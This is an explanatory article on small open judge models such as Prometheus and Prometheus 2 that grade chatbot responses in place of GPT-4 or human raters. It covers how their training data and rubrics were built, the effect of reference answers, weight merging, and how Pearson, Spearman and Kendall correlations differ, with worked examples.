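# Small open judge models as substitutes for human and GPT-4 ratings of responses

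## What does it mean for a small model to grade in place of people or GPT-4?

A judge model is a language model that researchers use to grade the answers of other language models. Given a question and an answer, it outputs a score, usually from 1 to 5, often with a few sentences of comment. From 2023 the usual choice was GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, which outsiders can use only by sending their text to OpenAI's servers and paying for each request. That same year, researchers began to release much smaller models, trained only to grade, that anyone can download. *PROMETHEUS* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best known of these, in versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). *PROMETHEUS 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) introduced a successor that can also pick the better of two answers. *FairJudge* (2026) presents a later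 judge model and lists Prometheus alongside JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and M-Prometheus, a multilingual model from 2025.

If a small model's scores can replace those of people or GPT-4, a researcher can grade thousands of answers on local hardware without hiring raters or paying OpenAI. But matching people and matching GPT-4 are different standards, and a model can meet one without meeting the other.

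### Why free-form answers need judgement

A short program can mark a multiple-choice test by checking the chosen letters against a key, but a free-form answer has no such key. Researchers in machine translation and summarisation long used measures of word overlap instead. The two most common, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and short word sequences that an answer shares with a reference answer written in advance. This works tolerably when all good answers look alike, but otherwise good answers get low marks because they differ from the reference, as Kim and colleagues point out in the Prometheus 2 paper. The paper makes the same criticism of BERTScore, a later measure that compares meanings instead of exact words.

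Suppose someone asks for an explanation of photosynthesis that a twelve-year-old could follow. The answer "Leaves use sunlight to cook a sugary meal out of air and water" shares few words with a textbook paragraph on chlorophyll and glucose, but it may well be the better answer. Many questions that people ask chatbots don't even have a reference answer to compare with.

Researchers treat human ratings of responses as the gold standard. For *FLASK*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2023) recruited ten students at KAIST, a Korean university, and gave them a one-hour tutorial. Each student took 60 of the 200 questions, so three people covered every question. Raters saw the question, a reference answer and the answers of four chatbots with their names hidden, and scored each chatbot's answer from 1 to 5 against written criteria. *FLASK* reports that human rating cost $1.30 and took about 258 seconds per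 query, compared with 6 cents and about 2 seconds for GPT-4. It also reports that raters tended to choose scores near the middle of the scale and were prone to tiredness, since some material, such as computer code, takes real effort to check.

In March 2023, a group led from the University of California, Berkeley, tried GPT-4 as a grader in a blog post about its own chatbot, Vicuna. Three months later, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) examined the practice in more depth in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote 80 questions, each with a follow-up, collected about 3,000 votes on the answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students, and compared the votes with GPT-4's choices. They concluded that a strong model could approximate human preferences, but warned of several biases, including biases towards longer answers and towards whichever answer comes first in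 the prompt. By the end of the year, Kim and colleagues were describing grading by a powerful proprietary model as the de facto standard for long answers.

### One graded answer

The first Prometheus paper includes an example of a complete grading task. The question asks for an explanation of photosynthesis suitable for a middle school student. The answer being graded is accurate and ends with a plain one-sentence summary, but it uses the terms "biochemical reaction", "chlorophyll" and "chloroplasts", and gives the chemical formulas for water, carbon dioxide and glucose. The criterion is "Can the model's response be understood by a non-expert in the subject?" GPT-4 lists the technical terms as likely obstacles for a child, suggests a simpler opening analogy, and gives the answer 3 out of 5.

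Scoring one answer on a scale, as here, is called direct assessment. A rubric states the criterion and describes what earns each score. For the photosynthesis question, a rubric might give a 1 to an answer that only a biologist could follow and a 5 to one that assumes no scientific vocabulary. The judge model usually also gets a reference answer, which is an example that would earn a 5. Kim and colleagues explain in the first Prometheus paper that the reference answer saves the model from having to solve the problem itself before grading.

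The Prometheus 2 paper writes direct assessment as a function:

$$f_{\text{direct}}: (i, r, a, e) \mapsto (v_r, s), \quad s \in \{1, 2, 3, 4, 5\}$$

Here $i$ is the instruction or question, $r$ the response, $a$ the reference answer and $e$ the rubric. The model outputs a written comment $v_r$ and then the score $s$, so that it gives its reasons before choosing a number.

The main alternative is pairwise ranking, where the judge model receives two responses, $r_1$ and $r_2$, and picks the better one:

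$$f_{\text{pair}}: (i, r_1, r_2, a, e) \mapsto (v, s), \quad s \in \{1, 2\}$$

The comment $v$ now compares the two responses, and $s$ is the number of the better one. $e$ contains only the criterion, since there are no scores to describe. Pairwise ranking suits cases where two answers are close and a five-point scale would give both a 4. It becomes unwieldy with many models, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Ten models make 45 pairs for every question, and a hundred make 4,950. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *The BIGGEN BENCH*, had 103 models to grade and chose direct assessment because it let them add a new model without comparing it with all the old ones. However, Zheng and colleagues note that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

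Any capable language model can attempt either task if the prompt describes it. A small judge model such as Prometheus has also been fine-tuned, which means trained further on examples of one particular task. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) divides the usual procedure into three steps. Researchers collect questions, answers and grades, put them into a fixed template, and train the model to produce the grade, often with an explanation, from the question and answer. The grades in the training data can come from people or from a larger model, which for Prometheus was GPT-4.

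### Reasons for an open substitute

GPT-4 was already far cheaper than human raters, but in the first Prometheus paper, Kim and colleagues gave three reasons to replace it.

One objection to using GPT-4 as a grader is that it is closed. OpenAI doesn't disclose how the model works, so other researchers can't examine or improve it as a grader. Relying on it also gives a company that sells a language model control over how language models are measured.

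Another complaint about using GPT-4 as a grader is that OpenAI updates its models on its own schedule, and scores from different versions may not match. A research group repeating an experiment a year later may find that the grader has changed. It changed even between the Prometheus papers. The first takes its reference scores from GPT-4 version 0613, while the second uses version 1106 for most of the same test material.

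GPT-4 was also expensive. Kim and colleagues estimated that using it to grade four kinds of model, each in four sizes, on 1,000 questions could cost over $2,000. That is 16,000 gradings at roughly 12 cents each for a single comparison, and a group developing a model would want to repeat the comparison after every change in training. Of the three reasons, cost is the most likely to become outdated, because the estimate reflects 2023 prices.

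A fourth reason is privacy. In their advice to users, Kim and colleagues point out that a group with an unreleased model may not want to send its outputs to OpenAI. Huang and colleagues also name privacy leakage as a reason researchers turned to judge models they could run themselves.

A downloaded model solves most of these problems. The file doesn't change, so the version problem disappears, though scores can still vary from run to run because Kim and colleagues sample the model's output with some randomness. No data has to leave the user's own machines, and the only costs are hardware and electricity. The objection to closed models is harder to answer. Anyone can inspect Prometheus and its training data, but GPT-4 wrote the grades in that data. If Prometheus learned to grade as GPT-4 does, it also learned GPT-4's preferences, and nobody outside OpenAI can trace where those came from.

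### Scoring as GPT-4 does and scoring as people do

Researchers test a judge model by comparing its scores with those of a reference rater, which may be a group of people or a larger model. They usually report the result as a correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. What the result shows depends on the reference rater, since evidence that a judge scores as GPT-4 does isn't necessarily evidence that it scores as people do, or vice versa.

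GPT-4 gave the photosynthesis answer a 3. If three science teachers, thinking of their own pupils, would each give it a 2, then a judge model that outputs 3 agrees with GPT-4 but not with the teachers. Such gaps may not cancel out over many answers, because some of them are systematic. Ye and colleagues report that model graders tend to favour long answers and answers written in a style like their own. A small model that copied GPT-4's grades perfectly would reproduce both biases, so it would be no closer to people's ratings than GPT-4 is.

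Whether a small model needs to match GPT-4's ratings or people's ratings depends on the use. A researcher who wants to extend an existing table of GPT-4 scores without paying for more of them only needs the model to match GPT-4. Someone who wants to know whether readers will find a chatbot's answers clear needs it to match people, and agreement with GPT-4 is at best indirect evidence of that.

The first Prometheus paper tests agreement with people and agreement with GPT-4 separately, though on very different scales. Kim and colleagues paid crowd workers to score 45 test items, none of them on mathematics or coding, but used 2,360 items for the comparison with GPT-4. Other judge models can also cause confusion because their test sets differ in who supplied the correct answers. According to Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 supplied them for JudgeLM, while people supplied them for PandaLM and Auto-J.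 A high score on JudgeLM's own test therefore shows closeness to GPT-4 rather than to people.

### The evaluation sets

Most of the evidence on Prometheus and its successors comes from five evaluation sets, each a collection of responses with reference scores. The counts for the first four come from the Prometheus 2 paper.

| Evaluation set | Prompts | Responses | Who supplied the reference scores |
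| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna Bench | 80 | 320 | GPT-4; Claude 3 Opus |
| MT Bench | 80 | 320 | GPT-4; Claude 3 Opus |
| FLASK | 200 | 800 (about 2,000 scores) | People; GPT-4; Claude 3 Opus |
| Feedback Bench | 200 | 1,000 | GPT-4, as a target set before it wrote the response |
| BiGGen Bench | 765 | 3,236 | People |

Vicuna Bench and MT Bench reuse the Berkeley group's questions. For the first Prometheus paper, Kim and colleagues wrote a separate rubric for every question and had GPT-4 write the reference answers. GPT-3.5 and the same three open models of 13 billion parameters wrote the responses in both sets. In MT Bench, the judge model grades only the reply to the follow-up question, with the earlier conversation as context.

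A correlation "on MT Bench" is normally with the 1-to-5 reference scores in the table, which come from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, not from people. The 3,000 human votes that Zheng and colleagues collected are choices between pairs of answers, and researchers use them as a separate test of pairwise ranking.

FLASK has 1,740 questions drawn from 122 older datasets, but judge models are tested on only the 200 that the KAIST students rated. It has twelve rubrics for skills such as factuality, completeness and conciseness, and about three apply to each question. The Prometheus 2 paper gives the figure 2,000 once as the number of responses and once as the number of judgements. Four models answering 200 questions produce 800 responses, so 2,000 must be the number of judgements, with most responses receiving more than one because they are scored on several rubrics.

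Kim and colleagues made Feedback Bench, the in-domain test set for Prometheus, in the same way as the training data. They prompted GPT-4 to write a response that would deserve a given score, say a 2, and used that 2 as the reference score. No person or model graded the finished responses. The photosynthesis answer is one of these responses. A judge model does well here by recovering the score that GPT-4 was told to aim for, which is a different task from predicting the score GPT-4 would give if it read the response without knowing the target.

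BiGGen Bench is the largest source of human scores among the five. (The 3,236 figure comes from the body of the paper; the counts in its appendix add up to 3,200.) It spans 77 tasks, from planning a trip to revising code, and every question has its own rubric. Kim and colleagues recruited 102 crowd workers, 27 of whom qualified to grade by scoring a handful of trial items and reaching a correlation of at least 0.6 with GPT-4's scores. The researchers set this threshold to exclude people who would give everything a 3, and ran simulations to check that it did. But it also excluded anyone who graded carefully and disagreed with GPT-4. Except on the multilingual questions, which were graded by the people who wrote them, the human scores therefore come from raters selected for resembling GPT-4. A judge model trained on GPT-4's grades can probably match these scores more easily than those of an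 unscreened group.

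## How is a small model trained to grade on a rubric?

A model meant to follow any rubric a user writes must learn from answers graded on many different rubrics. Earlier collections mostly used a few broad criteria such as helpfulness, so Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 write a new one, the Feedback Collection, to train the first Prometheus. It has 1,000 rubrics, 20,000 questions and 100,000 responses, each with a comment and a score. The researchers wrote the first 50 rubrics, and GPT-4 wrote nearly everything else.

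### The Feedback Collection

Kim and colleagues expanded their 50 rubrics to 1,000 by showing GPT-4 four of their own at a time, picked at random, and asking it for a new one. They also had GPT-4 paraphrase the new rubrics so that the trained model wouldn't depend on a particular wording. They repeated this process for ten rounds.

For each rubric, GPT-4 then wrote 20 questions to which the criterion applies, since a rubric about whether a text is formal enough to send to one's boss wouldn't help grade a mathematics problem. In the same request, GPT-4 wrote a reference answer that would earn a 5.

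Finally, GPT-4 wrote five responses to every question, one for each score from 1 to 5, with a comment on each. That gives 20,000 responses at every score. The even spread matters because a model trained mostly on 5s can do well in training by giving everything a 5. Real data tends to have this problem. When the researchers built a second training set from FLASK's responses, the scores were so skewed towards 5 that they kept only 30,000 of 67,500.

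They also controlled length, because model graders tend to favour long answers. They asked for each response to have as many sentences as the reference answer, and most responses were about 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, whatever their score.

### Scores chosen before the responses

Kim and colleagues chose each score in the Feedback Collection before GPT-4 wrote the response, as in Feedback Bench, the in-domain test set. They had GPT-4 write a response to match the score and a comment explaining why the response would get it, then used that score as the correct grade for training.

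Asking GPT-4 to write a response for each score is an easy way to get bad and middling answers in equal numbers, but the grades are only as good as GPT-4's ability to write responses that deserve them. When GPT-4 graded such responses without knowing the intended scores, its grades had a correlation of only about 0.74 with the intended ones, where 1 is perfect. The checks on the collection were automatic and covered how much the rubrics' wording overlaps, whether the descriptions grow steadily more positive from 1 to 5, and how long the responses are, but not whether each response deserves its score.

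The comments have a similar weakness, because GPT-4 wrote them to justify a score that was already fixed. For example, its comment on the photosynthesis answer from the in-domain test set credits the answer with using analogies, but the answer contains none. A model trained on such comments learns what a justification for a score of 3 sounds like, which isn't quite the same as learning to find an answer's faults.

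### Training Llama 2 to write a comment and a score

Each training example is one long text, which opens with a short description of the task and has a marker (the word RESULT in brackets) between the comment and the score. The photosynthesis example looks like this, with the output that Prometheus produced:

| Part | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Question | Explain photosynthesis so that a middle school student could understand it |
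| Response | Accurate, but with chemical formulas and terms such as "chloroplasts" |
| Reference answer | Compares plants to little chefs who need sunlight, water and carbon dioxide as ingredients |
| Rubric: criterion | Whether a non-expert can understand the response |
| Rubric: scores | 1: full of jargon; 2: some explanation, but still heavy jargon; 3: somewhat clear, but still hard in places; 4: only a few complex terms; 5: no reliance on jargon |
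| Output: comment | The main ideas come across, but several terms lack explanation and there is no relatable analogy |
| Output: score | 3 |

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-Chat, a chatbot that Meta had released for download, in its 7 and 13 billion parameter versions (7B and 13B for short). Fine-tuning here means adjusting the parameters $\theta$ so that the model gives a higher probability to each next token of the desired output. The quantity to minimise for one example is

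$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, i, r, a, e)$$

where $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the comment followed by the score, and $i$, $r$, $a$ and $e$ are the question, response, reference answer and rubric. The sum leaves out the tokens of the input. When the researchers included them, the model graded poorly.

The score comes last in the formula, so the model computes it from its own comment as well as from the input. The formula treats the score as a token like any other, so when the right answer is 5, it doesn't count a 4 as a smaller mistake than a 1. The model has to learn the order of the numbers from the examples.

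Fine-tuning helps partly by making the output format reliable. Without it, Llama-2-Chat often wrote things like "Score: 4 out of 5" instead of following the template, and the researchers needed extra rules to extract a number.

### What the rubric, comment and reference answer contribute

Kim and colleagues retrained the 7B model with one part of the training data missing at a time to find out which parts matter. The figures below are Pearson correlations. The first column compares the model's scores with the intended scores on in-domain responses, using rubrics that do not occur in the training data. The second compares the model's scores with GPT-4's on Vicuna Bench.

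| Training data for Prometheus 7B | Unseen rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| Without rubric | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| Without comment | 0.673 | 0.413 |
| Without reference answer | 0.626 | 0.349 |

Leaving out the rubric lowers the figures in both columns by 0.10. On in-domain responses whose rubrics occur in the training data, the drop is only 0.02 (from 0.860 to 0.837), probably because GPT-4 wrote each question to suit its rubric. A model that has trained on 20 questions about formality, say, can guess the criterion from the twenty-first. It can't do this with a new rubric, which is what most users have.

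The result for comments is harder to interpret. The loss is large in the first column but only 0.044 on Vicuna Bench, which could be chance with 320 responses. Huang and colleagues later trained models on the same data to output only a score. One of these, built on the Vicuna chatbot, reached 0.831 on unseen rubrics, slightly above the 0.815 for the same chatbot trained to write text. DeBERTa, an older and far smaller model, reached 0.813. So a model can apparently learn these scores without writing a comment first, and the drop that Kim and colleagues found may come from some detail of how they trained or ran the score-only version. Comments are still useful to people who want to know the reason for a score.

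Kim and colleagues also tested whether the variety of rubrics matters, using a 13B model trained on the 30,000 FLASK examples, which share just twelve rubrics. It scored 0.454 on unseen rubrics, compared with 0.860 for Prometheus 13B and 0.450 for Llama-2-Chat 13B with no further training. This comparison overstates the effect of variety, because the test responses come from the same process as Prometheus's training data. On Vicuna Bench, where neither model has that advantage, the twelve-rubric model scored 0.307 and Prometheus 0.466. The twelve-rubric model scored higher on FLASK's own test questions, 0.517 to 0.467, so a group that always grades on the same few criteria may be better off training on those.

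### Why a reference answer helps

In both tests, removing the reference answer reduced performance the most. A reference answer lets the model grade largely by comparing two texts, instead of having to solve the problem first. If a response gives 17 × 24 as 398 and the reference answer gives 408, a model that can't multiply can still mark the response wrong.

One example from Kim and colleagues shows Prometheus rejecting a wrong answer without finding the right one. Just after sunrise, a man faces a pole whose shadow falls to his right, and the task is to say which direction he is facing. The shadow points west, away from the sun, so he is facing south. ChatGPT answered east. Prometheus gave that answer a 1 and called it inaccurate, but then said the man was facing west.

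Comparison works less well for code, because two correct programs can differ in almost every line and a single wrong variable can break a program. Another printed example is a program meant to count how often one word occurs in a file. Because of a misused variable, it compares each word with itself and so counts every word. GPT-4 found the bug and gave the program a 3, but Prometheus gave it a 5 and praised its error handling.

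Reference answers affect strong graders as well. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, had GPT-4 judge the same answers with and without a reference answer, and its scores differed in most cases. For Prometheus 2, Kim and colleagues measured the effect against human scores on FLASK:

| Judge model | With reference answer | Without | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.545 | 0.425 | 0.120 |
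| Mistral-7B-Instruct, not fine-tuned for grading | 0.374 | 0.331 | 0.043 |
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 0.679 | 0.616 | 0.063 |

Training explains the small model's larger loss better than weaker knowledge does, because Mistral-7B-Instruct, the model from which Prometheus 2 7B was built, lost only a third as much. Every example in the Feedback Collection includes a reference answer, so Prometheus 2 was never trained to do direct assessment without one. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that their own judge models did badly with reference answers if trained without them, and vice versa. They remedied this by randomly leaving the reference answer out of some training examples.

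The penalty was smaller on BiGGen Bench, where Prometheus 2 7B lost 0.052 and GPT-4 lost 0.045. Even without a reference answer, Prometheus 2 7B matched the human scores on FLASK better than Mistral did with one.

The small judge needs a reference answer to grade against. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for Vicuna Bench and MT Bench, so the judge depends on GPT-4 at grading time as well as in training. A mistake in a reference answer can lead to a wrong grade.

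### Prometheus 2 and merged weights

To teach Prometheus 2 pairwise ranking as well as direct assessment, Kim and colleagues built training pairs from data they already had. The data had five responses to each of 20,000 questions, which made ten pairs per question and 200,000 in total. In each pair, the response written for the higher score counted as the better one. GPT-4 wrote a new comment for every pair explaining why that response was better.

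The verdicts in this second dataset, the Preference Collection, therefore come from the scores GPT-4 was given before it wrote the responses. Five annotators checked 200 of the new comments and found 99.5% of them consistent with the verdict. The annotators checked three things in total, but not whether the right response had won.

The obvious way to get one model for both formats is to train it on both datasets together. Kim and colleagues instead trained two copies of the same base model, one on each dataset, and then combined the copies. If $\theta_d$ stands for all the parameters of the direct assessment copy and $\theta_p$ for those of the pairwise copy, the simplest combination is

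$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_d + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_p$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, each parameter of the merged model is the average of the corresponding parameters in the two copies. The merged model is the same size as either copy, so it takes no more compute to run.

The final models use a variant called DARE, which works on the changes that fine-tuning made to the base model $\theta_0$. It sets a randomly chosen share of the changes to zero and scales up the rest to compensate:

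$$\theta = \theta_0 + \alpha\,D(\theta_d - \theta_0) + (1-\alpha)\,D(\theta_p - \theta_0)$$

Here $D$ is the dropping and rescaling. If it drops nothing, the formula reduces to the simple average above. The idea is that many of the changes are redundant, and that removing them leaves fewer places where the two copies conflict. In practice it made little difference. On four direct assessment sets the 7B model averaged 0.660 with DARE and 0.652 with plain averaging. (The list of training settings gives plain averaging for the 7B model, but the published results match the DARE version.)

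Merging did better than training on both formats together. In the next table, the direct assessment figures are average correlations with GPT-4's scores on Vicuna Bench, MT Bench and FLASK. The pairwise figures show how often the model agreed with people's choices, averaged over three sets. The larger base model is Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct.

| Training | Mistral 7B: direct | Mistral 7B: pairwise | Mixtral 8x7B: direct | Mixtral 8x7B: pairwise |
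| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One format only | 0.539 | 72.6% | 0.625 | 75.4% |
| Both formats together | 0.485 | 73.1% | 0.595 | 75.3% |
| Merged | 0.624 | 73.5% | 0.670 | 79.2% |

The average of 0.624 is probably a little too high. It includes a figure of 0.659 for FLASK, but Kim and colleagues report 0.617 for the same model in their main results. With the lower figure, the average is 0.610, still the best of the three. For pairwise ranking with the 7B model, merging beat joint training by less than half a percentage point.

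Why merging works is unclear. Averaging two models can help just by cancelling their individual errors, so Kim and colleagues also merged two direct assessment models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The merged model averaged 0.517, slightly worse than a single direct assessment model. The benefit seems to need both formats, but training one model on both at once did worse. The researchers guess that the two tasks are similar enough for the merged parameters to work but different enough to interfere when one model learns them together.

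Much of the progress from the first Prometheus to the second also came from the newer base model. On MT Bench, the original Prometheus 7B's scores have a correlation of 0.378 with GPT-4's. Mistral trained on the same Feedback Collection reaches 0.561, and merging lowers this slightly to 0.548. On Vicuna Bench, merging helps more than the new base model does. The base model raises the correlation from 0.484 to 0.537, and merging raises it further to 0.666.

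### How other judge models got their labels

JudgeLM, PandaLM and Auto-J all learned from verdicts on existing responses. For JudgeLM, Zhu and colleagues collected answers from 11 open models to 105,000 tasks and had GPT-4 score them in pairs. JudgeLM outputs its scores before its reasons, so a user can save time by stopping it after the scores. Unlike in Prometheus, this order prevents the reasons from influencing the scores.

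In *PandaLM*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the weaker GPT-3.5 to compare answers from five small models. GPT-3.5's verdicts often depended on which answer came first, so they had it judge each pair twice, with the order swapped, and discarded the pair if the verdict changed. This left 300,000 examples.

Auto-J is the only one of the four models whose training labels were checked against human judgments. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, started from public datasets in which people had chosen between two responses. They gave GPT-4 hand-written criteria for 58 kinds of task, such as planning or summarising, and kept its verdict only where it agreed with the human choice. That left 3,436 pairs, to which they added 960 single responses that GPT-4 graded with no human choice to check against. They left the criteria out of Auto-J's input because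 early versions that were given the criteria tended to just paraphrase them. Auto-J had to learn the criteria from GPT-4's comments, so unlike Prometheus it didn't learn to apply a rubric that a user supplies.

### Rubrics written by people and by models

Prometheus grades on whatever rubric it gets, so a user with thousands of questions might have a language model write the rubrics. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, March 2026) tested how well this works. The researchers took 1,147 pairs of responses from existing datasets, looking for pairs likely to mislead a judge, for instance because the worse response was much longer or better formatted. People then wrote a rubric for each question without seeing the responses. Each rubric is a checklist of two to ten yes-or-no items, unlike the five-level scales that Prometheus uses.

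The researchers tested each judge with no rubric, a rubric it wrote itself and a human rubric. DeepSeek-v3.2 picked the better response in 38.8% of pairs with no rubric, 57.8% with its own and 84.9% with the human one. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 57.3%, 60.4% and 82.5%. Across the seven models compared, human rubrics beat the models' own by 22 to 28 percentage points. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary responses, because these pairs were chosen to be misleading.

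Using more compute to generate rubrics didn't close the gap with human rubrics. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at around 57% however many rubrics it generated, up to 32. With human rubrics, it rose from 75.4% using two items to 85.3% using eight.

The models' rubrics failed mostly by leaving things out. Zhang and colleagues compared five methods of generating rubrics, which recovered only 26% to 54% of the items that people had listed. In one case, a user wanted Java code to convert SQL database queries to the format used by another system, MongoDB, and "to handle all the cases". Handling every case isn't realistic, and the human rubric required the response to acknowledge this. The model's rubric was written as if the demand could be met, and it required particular software libraries. Under that rubric, a response that falsely claimed to cover everything scored higher than one that explained the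 problem and offered a partial solution.

Judges can still grade wrongly with a good rubric. Even the best ones got about 15% of pairs wrong when using human-written rubrics. In one of these pairs, the rubric required complete code that the user could paste in. The judge noted that one response lacked this, but chose it anyway for its better explanation.

GPT-4 wrote every question in the Feedback Collection to suit the rubric, so Prometheus never trained on a rubric that missed the point of the question. It will therefore probably apply a bad rubric as readily as a good one, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test Prometheus.

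## What do Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations measure?

The correlations quoted so far for Prometheus are mostly Pearson correlations. Papers on judge models often also report Spearman and Kendall correlations. All three range from −1 to 1, but they are calculated differently, so the same scores can give quite different values.

### Pearson and Spearman

Suppose people give five responses scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge model gives the same responses 2, 2, 2, 5 and 5.

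| Response | A | B | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People's score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Judge's score | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Rank of judge's score | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Pearson's coefficient, $r$, measures how close the points would lie to a straight line if one plotted the judge's scores against people's. With $h_i$ for the human score of response $i$, $m_i$ for the judge's score, and bars for averages, it is

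$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)(m_i - \bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2 \, \sum_i (m_i - \bar m)^2}}$$

Each product in the numerator is positive when both raters score the response above their own average or both score it below. The denominator is the largest value the numerator could reach, given how spread out the two sets of scores are. Here the averages are 3 and 3.2, the products add up to 9, and $r = 9/\sqrt{10 \times 10.8} = 0.866$.

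Spearman's coefficient, $\rho$, is Pearson's coefficient computed on ranks instead of scores. Tied responses each get the average of the places they occupy, so the three 2s, in places 1 to 3, get rank 2, and the two 5s, in places 4 and 5, get rank 4.5. This gives $\rho = 7.5/\sqrt{10 \times 7.5} = 0.866$, which happens to equal Pearson's coefficient here because the judge used only two different scores and people's scores are the same as their ranks.

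Many papers give a shortcut for Spearman, $1 - 6\sum d_i^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $d_i$ is the difference between a response's two ranks and $n$ is the number of responses. The shortcut is exact only when there are no ties. In the example it gives 0.875. Scores from 1 to 5 have many ties, so it is safer to compute the ranks and use the full formula.

Pearson and Spearman differ when two sets of scores rise together but not in a straight line. If the judge scored the five responses 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100, Spearman would be 1, because the order is perfect, but Pearson would be 0.894. They also differ when one score lies far from the rest. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) compares the number of errors a judge model reported in summaries of mental health records with the number a human annotator upheld. Spearman was 0.768 and Pearson only 0.511, mostly because of one summary in which the judge reported 100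 errors and the annotator upheld 5.

A five-point scale leaves no room for extreme outliers, so the choice between Pearson and Spearman usually matters less for rubric scores. Pearson still treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which a rubric doesn't guarantee, while Spearman uses only the order of the scores.

### Kendall's tau and tied scores

Kendall's coefficient, $\tau$, works on pairs of responses. A pair is concordant if both raters put the same response higher, and discordant if they disagree about which is higher. If either rater gives the two responses the same score, the pair is tied and is neither. With $C$ concordant pairs and $D$ discordant ones, the simplest version divides the difference by the number of all pairs:

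$$\tau_a = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The five responses above make ten pairs. The judge orders six of them as people do and ties the other four (three pairs among A, B and C, and the pair D and E). No pairs are discordant, so $\tau_a = 6/10 = 0.60$.

With ties, $\tau_a$ can't reach 1. The more common version, $\tau_b$, corrects for this:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m)}}$$

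$T_h$ is the number of pairs tied only in the human scores, and $T_m$ is the number tied only in the judge's scores. In the example, $T_h = 0$ and $T_m = 4$, so $\tau_b = 6/\sqrt{6 \times 10} = 0.775$. Two papers could therefore report "Kendall's tau" as 0.60 and 0.775 for identical scores.

Both figures are below the 0.866 of the other coefficients, and ties aren't the only reason. Suppose the judge gives the scores 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5, with no ties. It orders eight of the ten pairs correctly, and Pearson and Spearman are both 0.8. Kendall subtracts the two wrong pairs from the eight right ones and comes to 0.6. For continuous scores that follow a bell curve, the link is exact:

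$$\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(r)$$

A Pearson correlation of 0.5 then corresponds to a Kendall correlation of 0.33, 0.7 to 0.49, and 0.9 to 0.71. A judge with a Kendall correlation of 0.49 may well be better than one with a Pearson correlation of 0.60, so a ranking that mixes the two measures can be misleading.

Ties caused trouble in machine translation research well before small judge models were common. The Workshop on Machine Translation holds a yearly contest for automatic metrics, which are programs that score translations, and ranks them by their correlation with human scores. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) found that the contest had used several versions of Kendall's tau over the years, which treated ties differently. None rewarded a metric for giving equal scores to two translations that people also scored equally.

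In their example, the human scores for six translations are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. The first metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1, which gets one of the fifteen pairs wrong. The second gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which gets six pairs wrong because the four translations with equal human scores all receive different scores. Yet $\tau_b$ is 0.78 for the first metric and 0.77 for the second, and $\tau_a$ is higher for the second, at 0.60 compared with 0.47.

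On real data, the number of ties varied widely between metrics. In the English-to-German part of the 2022 contest, people's scores tied in 53% of the pairs that Deutsch and colleagues compared. A metric that prompts GPT-4 for a score tied in 70% of them, and Metric-X, a trained metric with decimal scores, tied in under 1%. One version of tau from earlier contests counts a metric's tie as a mistake if people's scores differed. When the researchers randomly broke the ties of a metric that had many, its tau under this version rose from −0.46 to about 0.15, although random choices add no information about quality.

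Averaging correlations computed separately for each source sentence creates a further problem. If a metric gives all translations of a sentence the same score, its Pearson, Spearman or Kendall correlation for that sentence is undefined (zero divided by zero), and in practice the sentence drops out of the average. A metric's average can therefore rise if it gives constant scores where it would otherwise do badly. For example, MaTESe had a $\tau_b$ of 0.281 and Metric-X only 0.270, but MaTESe's figure covered 773 sentences and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773 sentences, Metric-X scored 0.296.

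Deutsch and colleagues propose replacing tau with the percentage of all pairs that the metric orders correctly or correctly ties. The two metrics in their example then get 93% and 60%. Because a metric with decimal scores almost never produces an exact tie, they also look for the threshold that suits each metric best and treat smaller score differences as ties.

This may not carry over to rubric scores, because human ties can mean different things. In the translation data, professional translators marked individual errors, and most ties were between two translations with no errors. A tie between two responses that both got a 4 for clarity is weaker evidence that they are equally clear. For this reason, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, doubt that ties on a five-point scale are as trustworthy. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues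 (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, point out that such a scale was never meant to rank responses against each other. They add that if raters score 100 responses from 1 to 5, at least 20 must share a score. The number of ties is still worth reporting next to a rank correlation, since a judge that outputs whole numbers from 1 to 5 will produce far more ties than one that outputs decimals.

Averaging several scores from the same judge breaks many of the ties between texts. When Gao and colleagues sampled up to ten scores per text from GPT-4 Turbo and averaged them, most of the Pearson and Spearman correlations with human ratings rose as the scores became finer, while the Kendall correlations hardly changed. Part of the difference between two judges' correlations can therefore come from how many scores are averaged for each.

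### Scores that correlate perfectly and never match

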